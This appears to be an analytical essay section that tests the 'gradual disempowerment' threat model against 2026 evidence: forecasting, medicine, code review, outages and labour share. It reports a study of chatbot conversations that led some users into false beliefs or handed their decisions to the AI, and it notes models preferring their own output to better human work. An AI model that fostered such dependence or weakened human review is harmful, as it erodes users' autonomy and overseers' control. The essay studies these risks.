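*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test than dependence. Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. To use invented figures, if there were an 80% chance that society came to depend on AI, a 40% chance that people then lost their influence, and a 30% chance that they could never regain it, the chance of all three would be just under 10%. People could intervene at each step. For example, a bank may depend on its software every day and still be able to switch it off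 if it keeps staff who can run its payments by hand.

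## Evidence on dependence on machine decisions today

Kaczynski's argument that people would drift into dependence on machines rests on questions of fact, such as whether banks and other organisations still keep people who could do the machines' work. By late 2026 there was some evidence on all four of his premises, which concern better machines, delegation, complexity and the harm of switching the machines off. Hardly anyone had gathered it with Kaczynski in mind, and most pieces of it cover only one profession, company or website.

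Machines do not yet do everything better than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

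This counts against Kaczynski's first premise as he stated it. But the tasks came from one small research organisation, and an employer may accept work at 82% of the standard if it costs far less. A machine can also be the best at one task while being mediocre at most others.

### Better forecasts and human forecasters

Google DeepMind's weather model is now better than people at predicting where a hurricane will go. From the start of 2026 to 6 September, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% five days ahead. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled the figures, and the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry explained them in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model also beat the official track forecasts at most time ranges in 2025. It only kept pace with the official forecasts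 of a storm's strength.

The centre adopted AI quickly. Its forecasters began using AI models in late June 2025, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 they added DeepMind's model to some of the multi-model blends they consult. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October of that year, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the outset that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

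People still issue the forecast. Brown said that a single model can change its prediction wildly from one run to the next, so specialists decide which models suit a particular storm and how to combine them. They also study live readings from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. Lowry wrote that the centre deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials rely on them when ordering expensive evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smaller errors overall, but its predicted track jumped about. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

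In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. When asked whether AI would replace forecasters, he answered "a resounding 'no'". Franklin's figures contradict his claim about skill, at least for storm tracks in 2026. Hogsett may have been thinking of a longer record, but an agency also has an interest in believing that its staff do better than the models.

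In this case, better results led forecasters to consult the machine within about a year, but they kept the final decision because they care about more than average error. A centre that judged itself only by track error would have good reason to publish the model's forecast unchanged. The forecasters can also still go back to conventional physics-based models, which they continue to use and which helped produce the data that the AI models learned from. They do not have to rely entirely on Google's goodwill either, because Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced that the company was making its cyclone model open source.

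### What people ask chatbots to decide

Forecasters find out within days whether the machine was right, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner never learns how the other choice would have turned out. People may therefore hand over such decisions without knowing whether the results are better.

*Who's in Charge?* measured how often conversations with Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments as their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. The study used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, rating each of the three risks from none to severe. In a severe case of the third risk, the user let the AI make many decisions in several areas of life.

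Severe cases of each kind appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, sent them unchanged and came back for the next message. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

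The ratings are approximate. They were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which might prefer low figures, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment, which might incline them towards high ones.

The study also leaves out most delegation. It does not count leaving technical work to the AI, or losing a skill that people no longer need, such as navigating by the stars once they have satellite navigation. Rates of disempowerment could therefore be low even if people hand over a great many decisions.

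Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were sending ratings. Users also gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Liking the answer may be enough to make people delegate, whereas Kaczynski assumed they would do so because machines brought better results.

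### Whether doctors lose the skill

Researchers can study doctors who perform colonoscopies to measure whether people lose an ability after relying on a machine. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

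In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of how well doctors detect adenomas without AI after it has been introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the study's design and results. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors continued to do some examinations without AI after the software arrived. The researchers compared these with examinations from the previous three months. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

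Nobody assigned patients at random, and each period lasted only three months, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain some of the fall. If doctors tended to turn the software on for patients who seemed at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill in this way.

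A later Norwegian trial produced contrary evidence. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Such a polyp is quicker to confirm than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

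| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. But the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

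The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost access to it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their results and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing.

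If skill does return, doctors would miss some growths for a while after such a machine was switched off, but they would not suffer the permanent loss on which Kaczynski's argument depends. However, every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. People who have never worked without the machine would have no earlier skill to recover. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. This is encouraging, but they compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

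### Who checks the programmers' work

Software companies have delegated far more to machines than hospitals have. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

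The average developer's monthly total of changes rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The typical change also became larger, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. After allowing for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers attribute a smaller gain, of about 46%, to AI itself. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and placed no limit on its use.

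The study found that people checked fewer of the changes made to the code. A colleague normally reads each change before it goes into the product, but the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes with comments from people fell from 39% to 21%. The study did not test whether the developers had become worse at programming.

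These percentages understate the shift, because the company was producing about 3.1 times as many changes. For every 100 changes in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unread. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unread. People were reviewing more changes than before, but about nine times as many went unread by humans.

These developers handed much of the checking to machines mainly because they had run out of time, not because the machines checked better. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of letting AI review AI. The developers' company has seen no obvious harm so far, since developers did not later undo a larger share of changes. But that measure would miss code that works today and that nobody will understand well enough to change in five years. Programmers also learn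 how their colleagues' code works partly by reviewing it.

The company could still reverse course, but it would take a lot of work. To restore the old 89% review rate, its people would have to review about 31% more changes than they do now, or the company would have to produce fewer. To restore the old rate of written comments, they would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes.

Public AI projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the calculation gave weight to individual contributors. But among the most heavily automated contributors, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

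### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to finish it.

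Nobody had to read the proof to know that it was correct. It is written in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check the steps mechanically. People still have to understand the statement it proves, including the definitions, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless, but the statement is short enough for mathematicians to inspect. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

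Kaczynski thought that once decisions became too complex for people, machines would be in control. A machine-checked proof is a counterexample of a sort, because people can rely on a result that they could not have produced and have not read. The obscurity may also be temporary. A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed it. At the same pace, a person could read it in under four weeks, but might still not understand why the proof works.

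This protection covers only questions whose right answer people can define exactly. Programmers can sometimes write such a definition for software. Nobody has a formal definition of a good budget or a fair prison sentence, so no program can certify one. Most of the decisions that keep a society running also lack a formal definition of the right answer.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, have tried to protect understanding by changing their submission rules. They wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions,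 and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

The rules are evidence that experts think results are being produced faster than people can understand them, and that an institution can respond. It is too early to know whether the rules work. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and somebody has to find time to judge twice as many papers.

Engineers who maintain large computer systems face a more practical version of the problem. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws in software, and administrators have to install the repairs quickly. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes Prince Kohli, who runs a software testing company, as saying that they often do so "without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems". His company benefits from this worry, but a series of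 failures in November, which Deutscher also describes, made it more plausible.

### What happens when the machines stop

Large outages are the closest thing to an experiment in switching the machines off. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists outages at cloud companies, which rent out computing power and software from their own data centres. Four failures from 2026 show how much the fallbacks differed.

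| Outage | What stopped | How long | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March | Computing in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, after drone strikes | Repeated disruption over several weeks | Customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres |
| Google's London region, October | Services behind banks, courts and hospitals, after a power cable failed | About six hours | Google's other London sites, for customers set up to use them |
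| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot | Nearly a day for some customers | Delayed email waited in a queue |
| US air traffic network, 13 November | Aircraft communications and radar data | About five hours | Aircraft stayed on the ground |

Microsoft's failure affected the most people, though the number seems uncertain. Deutscher put it at 450 million users, while Haranas wrote of hundreds of thousands or more. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) put the downtime at just under a day for some customers. One supplier told Haranas that companies "could not work" and had lost millions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic reported trouble connecting to Microsoft's tools, according to CBS News' *Microsoft battling major worldwide outage* (2026), so the failure also affected people using other companies' AI.

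Microsoft extended the time that undelivered email could wait to 48 hours, according to a notice quoted in Gruber's *Microsoft, and Its Customers, Are Suffering a Global Cloud Outage* (2026). Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) later reported that some messages had never arrived, so the fallback was only partly successful.

The cause supports Kaczynski's point about complexity. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared only when planned maintenance, a transfer of traffic from Teams and the busiest hours in North America coincided. Each of these was routine, and even together they would normally have been harmless. The report fits poorly with a remark by the US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who linked that month's failures to companies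 fixing security flaws on a much larger scale than before.

The air traffic failure was more disruptive for travellers. Sources cited in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) said a network update caused it, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights, by Deutscher's count. But aviation can stop safely by keeping aircraft on the ground, while a hospital has no equivalent for a patient in the middle of an operation.

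None of these outages came close to the "suicide" that Kaczynski had in mind. They were also a mild test, because everyone expected the service to return and could wait for it, which would not work in a permanent shutdown. In none of the four cases did people mainly fall back on doing the same work by hand. Customers used another data centre, let their messages queue or stopped work altogether. That is a sign of real dependence on networks and stored data. It is weaker evidence of dependence on machine decisions, because these systems mostly carry messages and keep records, and people still decide what to do with them.

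AI services fail more often. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual, though outages of a single service are common. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies on users' complaints, counted 22 incidents at ChatGPT in the twelve months to that day, totalling about 22 and a half hours, so the service was available about 99.7% of the time. Frequent short failures may do some good, because they give people who use a chatbot for important work a reason to keep another way of doing it.

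### What employees earn

According to the gradual disempowerment account, people lose influence as the economy stops needing their work, so a fall in workers' share of income would be an early sign. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

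The figure differs from the labour share that *Gradual Disempowerment* used. Employee compensation leaves out all self-employed earnings, whereas the usual measures of labour's share include an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. A shift between employment and self-employment can therefore change one measure without changing the other.

A lower share also need not mean that anyone earns less, as the earlier example of relative disempowerment showed. Profits may have grown faster than pay in 2026, especially in the industries that supply the AI boom. Economists have blamed earlier declines on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms, all of which began long before chatbots. AI may be adding to the decline, but we cannot tell from the total by how much. Better evidence would be labour's share falling more in industries that had handed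 most of their work to AI than in similar industries that had not.
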